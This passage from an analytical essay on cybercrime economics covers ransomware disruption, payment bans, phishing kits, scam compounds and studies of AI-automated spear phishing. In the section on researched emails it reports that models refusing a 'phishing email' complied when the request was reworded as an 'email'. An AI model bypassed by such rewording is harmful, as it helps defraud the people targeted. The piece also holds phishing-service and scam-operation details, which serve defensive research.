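In February 2024, agencies from 12 countries seized LockBit's servers and gained access to its internal systems in Operation Cronos. The gang relaunched, but *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites a Chainalysis finding that LockBit's revenue had fallen by almost 80 percent. Pogorelec reports that LockBit named fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and dropped out of the ten most active groups. Researchers suggest that affiliates had found new partners in rival gangs and saw no reason to return.

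This effect has lasted more than two years, compared with about six weeks for the booter seizures of 2022. A booter customer only needs a working website, but a ransomware affiliate has to trust the developer with a share of the money, and sometimes with evidence that could lead to an arrest. The victim also has to believe the gang's promises. By exposing LockBit's records, the police damaged its brand, which Lyne and MacColl consider one of the foundations of the business. A few weeks later, another leading gang, BlackCat, damaged its own brand when it reportedly kept a $22 million ransom from the American company Change Healthcare and shut down without paying the affiliate who had carried out the attack.

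Total ransom payments fell by 29 percent in 2024, according to the latest estimates. Operation Cronos, BlackCat's collapse and the longer-term decline in payment rates probably all contributed, but no study has separated their effects.

The market then split into many small gangs. Check Point found 117 brands naming victims in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 had never appeared before. The ten most active groups accounted for 49 percent of named victims, down from 71 percent in the first quarter. A brand can be a single person or an old gang with a new name, so the number of criminals is uncertain. But Coveware reports that novices have entered the trade and that the ransomware-as-a-service model "has not recovered" from police action. Many small gangs use poorly designed malware, and victims can sometimes decrypt their files without paying, according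 to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

Police have since turned to the services that many gangs share. In May 2025, an international action called Operation Endgame seized servers and disrupted malware that gangs used to get into networks, and governments imposed sanctions on several hosting companies. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* argues that these suppliers are easier to disrupt than the gangs because they protect themselves less carefully. Darkweb IQ's count of private offers of access to networks rose at first, from 725 in May 2025 to 1,127 in June. It had fallen to 460 by November but rose again to 675 in January 2026. It is unclear from these figures whether the police caused the fall.

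### Payment bans and reporting duties

Governments have also tried to influence whether victims pay. Since May 2025, Australian law has required businesses above a certain size to tell the government within 72 hours if they pay a ransom. Britain's Home Office proposed going further in January 2025, with a targeted payment ban, a duty to report attacks and a system for checking other victims' payments in advance.

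On 3 December 2026, the British government announced which ransomware measures it would put into law. Public bodies such as schools, councils and hospitals, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations, will not be allowed to pay ransoms. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks. The government also promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026).

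Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the government has dropped a plan to make victims outside the sectors banned from paying ransoms notify officials before they pay. This would have given officials a chance to stop payments to sanctioned criminals. Victims will now disclose payments only afterwards. They must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and report again after 28 days.

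The ban is not yet in force, so nobody can measure its effect. The case for it is strongest for public bodies, because 72 percent of the local and state government organisations in the Sophos survey had paid a ransom, more than in any other sector. An affiliate who can buy cheap access to any of hundreds of networks might skip a hospital that cannot legally pay.

However, many attackers break in wherever they can and find out later whom they have hit. The British government will not publish a full list of the organisations it counts as critical infrastructure, so a gang may not know its victim is barred from paying. Gangs can also earn money from stolen data without the victim's help. In March 2026, criminals opened a marketplace called Leak Bazaar to sell data taken in ransomware attacks, according to Lyne and MacColl. Negotiators from the security company Sygnia warned in TechRepublic's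 *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* that the ban might also push some attackers to make more aggressive threats.

### Why each victim's choice hurts others

Paying a ransom can make sense for one organisation and still harm others. Suppose a company would lose $2 million by refusing and could end the crisis for $400,000, the median payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026. Its managers have good reason to pay. At $439 each, that payment would buy a gang access to about 900 more networks, but the company would suffer almost none of the resulting harm. The ransomware business would shrink if every victim refused, but each one gains little by being the first to refuse.

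Paying a ransom often turns out worse than managers expect. Veeam reports that only 10 percent of organisations that paid recovered more than 90 percent of their data, and that 69 percent of payers were attacked more than once. Paying may not cause the repeat attacks, since badly protected organisations may be more likely both to pay and to be attacked again.

Organisations also decide how much to spend on prevention, and the smaller ones struggle. In the Sophos survey, 34 percent of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before the criminals could encrypt data or demand money, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Small firms cannot pay large ransoms, but Coveware, quoted in SecurityWeek, considers them easier to disrupt, and gangs such as Akira and Qilin hit many of them with modest demands. The Home Office has acknowledged that its rules could be hardest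 on firms too small to afford specialist insurance or recovery help.

Hospitals have the same problem with higher stakes. They cannot tolerate long interruptions, and they often have few people who can respond. Part of the loss falls on patients, who had no say in the hospital's security budget. According to TechRepublic, the attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed a test result, contributed to a patient's death and harmed dozens of others. Veeam cites research that found a 35 to 41 percent increase in mortality when ransomware hit hospitals. A payment ban is therefore hardest to defend for hospitals, where people outside the organisation stand to lose the most.

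### Falling ransoms, rising damage

Defenders took a long time to respond. Ransomware-as-a-service took off in the mid-2010s, ransom payments peaked in 2023, and the most successful police operation came a year later. Britain's proposed ban on ransom payments is still not in force at the end of 2026.

The fall in payments since 2023 is progress, because gangs now work harder for each dollar. But ransoms are a small part of the harm. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 halted factories in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage, about three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced that year. According to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the average cost of recovering from an attack, excluding any ransom, rose by 11 percent to $1.7 million.

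If each of the nearly 8,000 victims named in 2025 had paid that average, recovery would have cost more than $13 billion, about 16 times the ransoms. That estimate is probably too high for the named victims, since many are smaller than the organisations Sophos surveys and a few huge losses can raise an average. But it leaves out unnamed victims and losses to customers, suppliers and patients.

Harm per organisation is harder to judge. The number of named victims rose by 6 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, but criminals also list more victims when more of them refuse to pay. A rise in recovery costs among surveyed victims does not show how many organisations became victims. The evidence suggests that harm has increased, but not by how much. Defenders have reduced what criminals earn, but they have not shown that they kept the damage from rising, as adequate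 adaptation would require.

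## When defence kept up, and how much four cases can show

The argument from precedent assumes that defence adapted well enough each time, and that it did so for reasons that will hold again. Both assumptions are still open. The table compares the four waves.

| Wave | Cost that fell | Cost that still bound | Who could act for everyone | Who bore the losses | Lag | Where attackers went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
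| Spam botnets | Sending email | Finding buyers and collecting their money | Large mail providers, card networks | Mail providers, their users, brand owners | At least 3 years for filters, 6 for payments | Other banks, generic drugs, disguised payments |
| Exploit kits | Infecting a computer through its browser | Fresh exploits and visitors with old software | Browser and plug-in makers | Computer owners and their banks | About 10 years from the first kit, 6 from Blackhole | Email attachments, fake updates, ClickFix |
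| DDoS-for-hire | Launching a flood of traffic | Overwhelming a large protection network; for home targets, almost nothing | Protection companies, for their customers only | Home users, website owners | About 3 years for websites, 16 and counting for homes | New web addresses, other reflectors, bigger botnets |
| Ransomware-as-a-service | Software and access to networks | Getting victims to pay | Nobody, though police could break up a leading gang | Victims, their customers and patients | About 10 years and counting | Data theft, smaller firms |

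Defence was adequate against spam, at a high price, and for websites behind large protection networks. Nobody has shown that it was adequate for households under DDoS attack or for the computer users whom exploit kits targeted, and the damage from ransomware has probably grown. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that defence adapted adequately each time. An optimist can still claim, more narrowly, that defence keeps up under certain conditions, but finding those conditions requires some idea of why a crime grows.

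### Why cheap tools alone did not make a crime grow

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Their model has six parts, which ransomware can illustrate:

- Preconditions are the infrastructure that lets a crime start. Ransomware gangs needed organisations that could not work without computers, and a way to collect ransoms, which cryptocurrency provided.
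- Barriers to entry keep newcomers out. An affiliate no longer has to write the malware or find a way into the network, because others sell both.
- Pathways to scale let the business grow. Developers recruited affiliates, so they did not have to carry out every attack themselves.
- Bottlenecks slow that growth. Someone has to deal with each victim, and the Cl0p gang seemed unable to do so for a thousand at once.
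- Weak defenders fail to stop the crime. Each ransomware victim gains little by being the first to refuse payment.
- Saturation sets a final limit, for instance when gangs run out of victims who will pay.

Cheap tools lower the barriers to entry, which correspond to the fixed cost in the profit formula, but they do little for a criminal who is stuck at a bottleneck. Fake antivirus software, for example, frightened people into paying to remove infections they did not have, and affiliates spread it for a commission. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reports that only 683 of 1,414 affiliates across three networks earned anything, while four of the 140 in one network made more than $500,000 each. Programmes could take on any number of unproductive affiliates because they paid only for sales. A jump in the number of would-be criminals therefore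 need not mean a similar jump in crime.

Money and people can also be bottlenecks. A post about the model on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, points out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to grow from its own profits. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry made up of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors, some of them organised much like firms. Of these people, a cheap tool replaces only some of the coders.

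Defence can restore barriers to entry for attackers. Clayton and colleagues noted that by 2015, spammers and filters had competed for so long that newcomers faced a very steep learning curve. Filters may therefore have protected inboxes partly by discouraging beginners, though nobody could count the people who were deterred.

The model is based on case studies and its creators' long experience with cybercrime. It is good at sorting the facts about a crime, but its creators suggested only that it "may help predict" new crimes. The pathway by which a crime grew is easy to identify afterwards.

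### A rule about chokepoints and incentives

The best results in the table came where a company stood between attackers and their targets and lost something when an attack got through. The pattern suggests that defence kept up where a few parties controlled a chokepoint and lost enough from attacks to act, and lagged where many separate victims had to act.

The point about cost is an old one in the economics of security. Moore and Anderson (2011) observe that systems tend to fail when the people responsible for protecting them don't suffer from the failure. Banks, for example, encourage customers to bank online because it saves on branches, but the customers bear part of the losses from the resulting fraud.

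The part about control needs more care, because a resource that many criminals use is not always one they depend on. Clayton and colleagues propose four checks:

1. Is the concentration real? PhishTank, a public list of phishing links, contained only about 40 percent of all such links but every one that imitated PayPal. Anyone who relied on it would have overestimated PayPal's share of the problem.
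2. Is there a structural reason for it? Criminal shops struggle to find a bank, so the few banks that accept them matter. If criminals share a supplier only because it is cheap, closing it may just scatter them and make them harder to track.
3. Can the criminals switch? China's domain registry raised its prices tenfold overnight, checked buyers' identities and limited how many addresses each person could register. Spammers all but stopped registering Chinese addresses and moved to Russian ones.
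4. Will whoever controls the resource act? Five companies that register web addresses, along with 12 name servers, accounted for half of the misspelled copies of popular addresses in one study. Those companies lost nothing from the practice and had little reason to stop it.

### Testing the rule on each wave

Spam fits the rule best because the groups behind its two main defences had different amounts to lose. The largest mail providers paid for extra servers and lost customers when filters failed, and they had strong filters by 2008. Card networks lost little from spam and did not start closing accounts systematically until late 2011, after brand owners had gathered the evidence. Both groups had the power to act, but the mail providers had more to lose and acted about three years earlier.

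DDoS-for-hire fits well too. Protection companies earn money by absorbing attacks, whereas an internet provider that checks for forged return addresses helps only other people's customers. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020), in *SAVing the Internet*, add that customers cannot see whether their provider runs these checks, so running them doesn't improve its reputation either. They studied 334 providers that together dominate the market in 61 countries and found evidence of missing checks at 250 of them. A provider's revenue and prices made no significant difference, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of money.

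But 78 percent of the networks that volunteers had tested did filter, even though they gained almost nothing by it, which the researchers call remarkable. In an earlier campaign, researchers and their partners got 92 percent of a particularly dangerous group of time servers repaired. Many separate parties can evidently act, but their effort fell short because booters need only a few careless networks and a few hundred reflectors. The rule should therefore apply to cases in which there are many parties and *nearly all* of them have to act before anyone is safe.

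Ransomware fits the pattern on damage but less well on payments. Nobody stands between the gangs and all their victims, and the damage has probably risen. But thousands of organisations, each deciding for itself, went from mostly paying ransoms to mostly refusing, at least among those that hired negotiators. This may be partly because a backup protects the company that buys it, whatever other companies do.

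Defence has a worse record at cleaning infected computers, which mostly helps people other than their owners. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied Conficker, one of the largest botnets ever seen, six years into the effort to clean it up. Several countries had set up national centres to help people remove such infections, but the paper found that these centres had "no visible impact" (quoted in The Register, 2015). Differences in countries' technological development and use of unlicensed software explained much more.

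**Exploit kits fit the rule worst.** Control was highly concentrated, so the rule would predict a quick response, but the response took about ten years, much longer than spam filters or DDoS protection for websites. The losses fell mainly on computer owners and banks, so a defender of the rule could say that software companies did not bear enough of the losses. But browser makers also competed on safety and did eventually act, and if they had acted quickly, the same defender could have cited that competition as the reason. The rule can be tested only if someone states beforehand how much a company must stand to lose, for example that it has to refund victims or will lose customers.

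Exploit kits also show a limit of the rule. Browser makers closed the route they controlled, and attackers went back to asking people to open files. Control over a chokepoint predicts what happens to one method of attack, which isn't enough to justify optimism about attacks overall.

### Nobody saw the waves without the defences

The standard of adequate adaptation compares harm with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Research on forged return addresses shows how misleading before-and-after comparisons can be. An earlier study reported that notifying network operators increased repairs by about half. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, tested this in a randomised trial of 2,320 operators. They tried eight combinations of message and channel, including comparisons with an operator's peers and, in Brazil,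 notices from the national security response team. Some operators in every group seemed to fix the problem, but those who received notices did no better than those who didn't.

Without the control group, the researchers could have credited their messages with repairs that would have happened anyway. The histories of the four waves have no control group. Spam might have become less profitable without pressure on payments, and people might have abandoned Flash without the browser makers' decisions. Evidence that favours quick fixes can have the same weakness. When researchers showed Dutch internet providers how their infection rates compared, the two worst caught up with the others within months. That is encouraging, but the study had only a few providers and no control group.

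### Cheap crimes that stayed small, and two missing waves

Spam botnets, exploit kits, booters and ransomware became famous because they caused a lot of trouble, but many other crimes that were cheap to commit never grew. In Japan, operators of mostly pornographic websites told visitors that they had entered a binding contract and owed a fee, typically around $500. The scam was easy to start and the punishment was light, but eight groups ran half of the scams seen between 2006 and 2009, and the trick seldom appeared in other countries. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues mention several programmes that tried to make money from plagiarised term papers, and write that most new criminal business ideas fail.

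A list of famous attacks therefore exaggerates how often cheap tools lead to a wave. It also leaves out attacks that defenders stopped so early that few people heard of them, which makes defence look slower than it is.

The list also omits some large waves. Criminals have long bought fake website accounts in bulk, and Thomas and colleagues found prices between $5 and $500 per thousand. A website controls its own sign-up page and suffers when fake accounts fill it with spam, so the rule predicts a good defence. Twitter disabled several million such accounts before merchants could sell them, but it did not change how people signed up, and the merchants were selling again within two weeks. When Google blocked sources of cheap phone numbers that merchants used to verify accounts, prices rose by 30 to 40 percent but the trade continued. Spammers also took over real people's accounts. One study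 found 14 million compromised accounts on Twitter, compared with nearly 5 million fake ones in the same period.

The four cases also leave out online Ponzi schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money. A software company, Gold Coders, supplied the code for three quarters of them, and researchers who traced the money thought the company had removed almost every barrier to entry. This wave made deception itself easier to sell, so it may be a closer precedent for AI than any of the four. The schemes relied on a few payment services, but Clayton and colleagues doubted that intervening where the trade was concentrated would be useful.

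### How much the four cases can support

Four cases are weak evidence for a rule, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a good rule would fit 80 percent of waves and a worthless one would fit half. Spam, DDoS-for-hire and ransomware count as fits, and exploit kits as a misfit. A good rule would produce three fits out of four 41 percent of the time, and a worthless one 25 percent of the time. Someone who began at even odds should then be about 62 percent confident that the rule is good. Adding fake accounts as a second misfit would lower that confidence to about 40 percent, so one extra case can reverse the conclusion. Even these figures are too favourable to the rule, because the same four cases suggested it.

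The cases are not fully independent either. Criminals used exploit kits to build botnets and botnets to spread ransomware, and they moved between these trades. One wave can therefore look contained on its own while crime as a whole grows. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that, according to surveys in several countries, cybercrime was about half of all crime by both volume and value. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, crime moved online over the previous decade without falling.

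The four cases therefore support only a conditional rule. An attack will probably lose most of its effect within three to ten years if a few parties control something that attackers cannot easily replace, and those parties lose money or customers when the attack succeeds. Attackers will then look for another way in. Defence may never catch up if it depends on nearly everyone acting for the benefit of others.

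The part about incentives has better support, because the data on internet providers and the failed botnet clean-up agree with it and add evidence beyond the histories of the four waves. The part about control rests mainly on spam filters and DDoS protection, and fake accounts and exploit kits both count against it. This is enough evidence to make it sensible to ask, about a new kind of attack, who controls the chokepoint and what they lose. Until those questions are answered, it is too little to justify a forecast that defence will keep up.

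## What social engineering cost before AI

In most earlier waves, one cost stayed high after the tools became cheap, and it limited what attackers could earn. Social engineering had such costs long before AI could write a convincing message. They varied with whether the fraudster sent one message to a million people, studied a single target before writing, or kept a conversation going for weeks.

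In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. If the cost doubles too, the attack is non-scalable.

- **Mass phishing** is scalable, because everyone gets the same email and the same fake website.
- **Targeted phishing**, or spear-phishing, is non-scalable, because someone has to research each target.
- **Conversation scams**, such as fake romances and promised inheritances, start with a message to many people. They stop being scalable when somebody answers.

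### Phishing kits and rented phishing services

Mass phishing was a commodity years before AI. A phishing kit is a ready-made package for setting up a fake website, such as a copy of a bank's login page. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found three main components:

- templates that imitate the pages of well-known companies;
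- a channel that sends whatever the victim types to the phisher, by email or through a messaging app;
- a screening step that hides the fake page from visitors who look like security companies or search engines.

Most kits were crude. About 22 percent had no screening, and 126 used the same list of blocked visitors almost unchanged. They still worked on some people. The researchers monitored 292 of the messaging channels for 101 days and collected 8,635 messages, which included 370 payment cards and 425 one-time codes that companies had texted to customers. The sample contains only kits that somebody had found, so it may be missing better-hidden ones.

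A small group of skilled authors supplied phishing kits to a much larger group of phishers, according to *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022), an analysis of more than 2,000 kits. Some kit authors also stole from their customers by hiding code in the kits that sent the stolen data to a third party, according to *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research.

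A phishing kit's buyer still had to put the site online and send the emails. Subscription services took over that work. In September 2021 Microsoft described one called BulletProofLink, whose operators hosted the site, sent the emails and delivered the stolen passwords to the customer. It offered over 100 templates and charged as little as $50 for a one-time hosting link and $800 a month for the full service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft Security details extensive phishing service operation* (2021). Computing's *Microsoft warns of a large-scale phishing-as-a-service operation* adds that new templates cost $80 to $100 each.

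Many companies responded to password theft with multi-factor login, which often asks for a one-time code. Phishing services adapted to this too. Tycoon 2FA, which appeared in August 2023, relayed information between the victim and the real login page while the victim signed in. The attacker ended up with a logged-in account, so the code gave no protection, although some newer login methods resist this trick. Cloudflare's *Threat brief* (2026) gives Tycoon 2FA's starting price as roughly $120.

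Trend Micro counted about 2,000 users of the phishing service Tycoon 2FA and more than 24,000 domains linked to it since 2023. In March 2026 authorities from six countries, working with companies, seized 330 domains at the core of the service. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that it kept operating, as many booters had after they were seized.

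### Stolen passwords were worth little

A phisher who has a bank password still has to get the money out, and Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need money mules, who receive a stolen transfer and send the money on in a form the bank cannot recall. Many mules don't know what they are taking part in, and each is useful for only one or two transfers.

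Herley concludes that recruiting money mules, not stealing passwords, limited this business. Criminals asked fractions of a penny for each dollar in a stolen account, as one would expect if they had far more passwords than they could use. Most of the money spent on the anonymous marketplaces went to cash-out services, which also fits his conclusion.

This applies best to consumer bank accounts. A company's email account can be worth more because an intruder can use it to get further into the company's network. Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* calls the service a major driver of such break-ins. Money mules were less of an obstacle for customers who wanted that kind of access.

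### Why most people with weak defences escaped

Phishing was cheap and users were careless, but there were far fewer victims than those conditions would suggest. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley cite a survey in which 90 percent of people reused passwords across accounts and 20 percent had used a pet's name or significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5 percent.

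They explain that two billion people used the internet, far too many for each to have a personal attacker looking for their weakest point. An attacker who wants to reach millions must choose one method and pay to try it on everybody, including the people it fails on.

They use the example of a bank customer whose password is her dog's name. Suppose that 1 percent of users do this, and that an attacker can automatically find the dog's name for 1 percent of users and the bank username for 1 percent. Multiplying these gives one account per million people searched. If 100 attackers try the same method, they all get into the same account, so if it holds $100, each can expect about $1 for searching a million people.

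The customer with the bad password is safe because most other people chose something else. Florêncio and Herley describe her as a free rider on everyone else's effort. Banks also stop some fraudulent transfers. The hijacking figures don't show how much each of these helped, because they don't distinguish an account that nobody attacked from one that the bank protected. The model excludes attackers with a personal motive or an interest in one particular victim. If its main point is right, though, many people were safe only because finding them cost attackers too much, and their own defences had never really been tested.

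### Targeted phishing paid only for valuable targets

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares the cost of personal attention with that of the Storm botnet's pharmacy email campaign. If the campaign's roughly 350 million emails cost as much as they brought in, about $2,800, an attacker who spent the same sum on one hour of minimum-wage work per target would reach 386 people, or about one for every 900,000 emails Storm sent.

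Personalised messages work better. Herley cites a study in which generic phishing emails succeeded 16 percent of the time and targeted ones 72 percent, or 4.5 times as often. But Storm's emails brought in less than a thousandth of a cent each. Earning 4.5 times as much would add less than three thousandths of a cent per email, so personalisation could be profitable at that scale only if it needed no human work.

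An attacker who researches targets by hand therefore has to find people who are worth much more than average and whose value is visible from outside. Wealth is concentrated enough for such people to exist, as fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the average wealth. But a rich person is a good target only if the attacker can deceive them and then move the money somewhere safe.

Profitable targets are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. By Herley's calculation, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Most people never received a carefully researched phishing email because the expected return from targeting them did not cover an hour of somebody's time.

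### Why an implausible email could earn more

Fraudsters who run conversation scams also have to separate the few people who will pay from the many who won't, and they can make the targets do some of the sorting. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at emails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who first helps pay the fees. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and a further 34 percent mentioned another West African country. The story was so well known as a scam that using it seems foolish.

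Herley's answer is that an outlandish story puts off nearly everyone who would later become suspicious. This helps the fraudster because sending the first email is almost free, but each reply starts a long exchange of messages and sometimes phone calls. People who reply and eventually pay are true positives. People who reply, take up the fraudster's time and then back out are false positives, and they can easily wipe out the profit.

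In an invented example, a fraudster sends ten million emails, earns $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 worth of work on each reply.

| | Plausible email | Outlandish email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 80 | 40 |
| Replies from people who won't | 20,000 | 500 |
| Income | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of handling replies | $401,600 | $10,800 |
| Result | loss of $241,600 | gain of $69,200 |
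| Result if each reply cost only $1 | gain of $139,920 | gain of $79,460 |

The outlandish email finds half as many victims as the plausible one, but it is the only one that makes money when each reply costs the scammer $20 to handle. At $1 a reply, the plausible email makes more money, and twice as many people lose their savings. The higher cost had protected people who would have fallen for the plausible email but not the outlandish one.

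Herley states the general condition as a formula. If a failed attempt costs *C* and a successful one brings a net gain of *G*, answering everyone pays only when

*share of people who will pay > C / (G + C)*

In the example, *C* is $20 and *G* is $1,980, so at least 1 percent of those who reply must pay for the attacker to break even. Only 0.4 percent of those who reply to the plausible email pay, compared with 7.4 percent for the outlandish one.

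When victims are rare, even a skilled fraudster misses most of them. Herley imagines 200 million users, of whom 2,000 would pay, each yielding 100 times the cost of an attempt. A fraudster who can tell a payer from a non-payer 90 percent of the time earns the most by approaching only 80 of the 2,000 payers. A beginner may also run out of money before finding the first victim. The chance of this is 60 percent for someone with $10,000 who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts.

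Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley's argument lacks data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may be the cheapest option for newcomers, most of whom fail, while a few fraudsters with better stories earn more. Nobody has settled this, and the emails alone aren't enough to tell whether the senders meant to put people off. But the claim about costs holds either way, as long as answering people who will never pay is expensive, and evidence from inside scam compounds supports that.

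### The workforce of a scam compound

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer poses as a friend or romantic partner for weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams on an industrial scale from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

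Their accounts divide the work into three stages:

1. **Hook.** Workers send large numbers of opening messages, such as a text to a supposed wrong number. They ask about age, job, family and investment experience, and their team decides whether to continue.
2. **Line.** Over weeks or months, workers build trust with frequent personal messages. They play a character with a prepared life story, who is usually attractive and wealthy.
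3. **Sinker.** Senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest. The victim sees false profits and can often withdraw a little money at first. Later, invented fees and frozen accounts extract more.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Roughly 87 percent worked on the first two stages, and the remaining 13 percent handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. These proportions may differ in other compounds.

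The low-level jobs needed little talent. One survivor described copying and pasting from prepared dialogues after being trained to give the target "emotional value". Managers enforced quotas with threats and violence. They also trapped workers in debt by overcharging them for basic goods, and one insider received a bill for breathing sea air.

Everything else at the start of the scam was cheap. Identities for setting up social media profiles cost $70 to $100. A survivor from a compound in Cambodia heard from a team leader that a replica investment website cost a little over $200, including its source code and versions for laptops, tablets and phones. Spread over a division of 300 people, that is less than a dollar per worker.

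Workers dropped people who had little money, rarely answered or kept expressing doubts. This suggests that staff time was scarce, since an organisation with hours to spare would have had no reason to give up on a doubtful target. Filtering by asking questions, unlike filtering with the Nigerian email, lets the scammer open with a believable message and still avoid spending weeks on someone who won't pay.

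The handover to senior staff shows that specialists were also scarce. Insiders said the last stage was too important to give to ordinary workers, since one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. But the last stage was short, so a few specialists could handle it for many workers.

### Which cost bound in each form

| Form | Cheap before AI | Binding cost | Evidence that it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
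| Mass phishing | Fake pages, hosting, sending emails | Turning stolen logins into money | Very low prices for stolen bank logins |
| Targeted phishing | Sending the message | Hours of research per target | A model of costs, with little direct measurement |
| Conversation scams | First contact, fake identities and websites | Hours of conversation per victim | 87 percent of staff in one division, early dropping of poor targets |

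Of the three, conversation scams offer the best evidence that persuasion was the scarce resource. The anonymous marketplaces had no ready supply of people who could talk to victims, so the syndicates used forced labour. This made each hour of conversation cheaper, but the scams still needed those hours, and the syndicates had to pay for housing, guards and protection from the local authorities to hold thousands of captive workers. Gressel and colleagues found in a small experiment that an AI chat partner could win people's trust, but insiders told them that trafficked workers still cost less than using a model.

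## How much cheaper AI makes deception, and how well it works

A carefully researched email used to take a person most of an hour, and a romance scam took weeks of chatting. Language models can now do most of that work. Since 2024, researchers have measured what this costs and how often people are fooled, first with emails and later with whole conversations.

### Researched emails for four cents

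Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and sent an email to match it. They recruited 101 people around universities with a $5 gift card and told them to expect marketing emails. They assigned each person at random to one of four groups and counted who clicked the link:

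- a spam email, toned down until it got past email filters: 12 percent;
- an email by human experts: 54 percent;
- emails that the tool wrote and sent by itself: 54 percent;
- the tool's emails after a person had checked them: 56 percent.

The tool found accurate, useful information about 88 percent of its targets and researched the wrong person in 4 percent of cases. The same work took the researchers about 34 minutes per person by hand. The tool's emails cost about four cents each. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email". The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates.

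Each group had only about 25 members, so a result of 54 percent is consistent with a true rate of roughly 35 to 70 percent. The tie between the experts and the tool also means less than it seems, because the experts did not research anyone individually. They sent their whole group the same invitation to join a research project open to all disciplines.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would earn. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that an attacker's time is worth either the average American wage, $34.55 an hour, or the average Russian one, $5.47. They had no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to a successful fraud, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which ranged from 0.6 to 7.9 percent with a median of 2.35 percent. At the median rate and the Russian wage, each expert email would lose about $1 and each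 automated one would earn about $1.58. Building the tool would take about $16,000 worth of a programmer's time, which the attacker would recover after about 10,200 targets.

This estimate counts half an hour of work for every expert email, although the experts wrote one email and sent it to 24 people. That half hour costs about 11 cents per recipient at the Russian wage, while the automated email costs 14 cents, including a minute of supervision. AI therefore saved no money on this group. It saves money when the targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all, which the researchers expect of any large group.

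The share of clicks that lead to money matters even more. Raising it from the lowest value to the highest increases the automated attacker's profit from $18 to $339 an hour, and nobody has measured where real phishing falls in that range.

### What larger trials found

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of personalised emails, with 7,700 participants. They started with only email addresses, which they used as search queries. The participants worked at TU Braunschweig, a German university, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The security company Phishing Tackle reports that personalised messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each. The gain is smaller than the 4.5-fold difference in the 2024 study, but the sample was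 about 75 times as large.

In another experiment, which ran for 11 months, about 9,000 people at a large university received emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that people who had fallen for earlier test emails were two to three times as likely to fall for the AI-written ones, even after awareness training.

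Personal details make phishing emails more persuasive only if they are accurate. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had a model write phishing emails to them. The emails used four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds that participants said they would open the link by 28 percent, so the odds were about twice as high for the most detailed emails as for the least detailed. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. As the emails became more personal, participants who didn't want to click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. If people behave the same way at work, security teams will hear less about the best-researched attacks. But the participants knew that the emails were simulated, and what people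 say they would do is weaker evidence than actual clicks.

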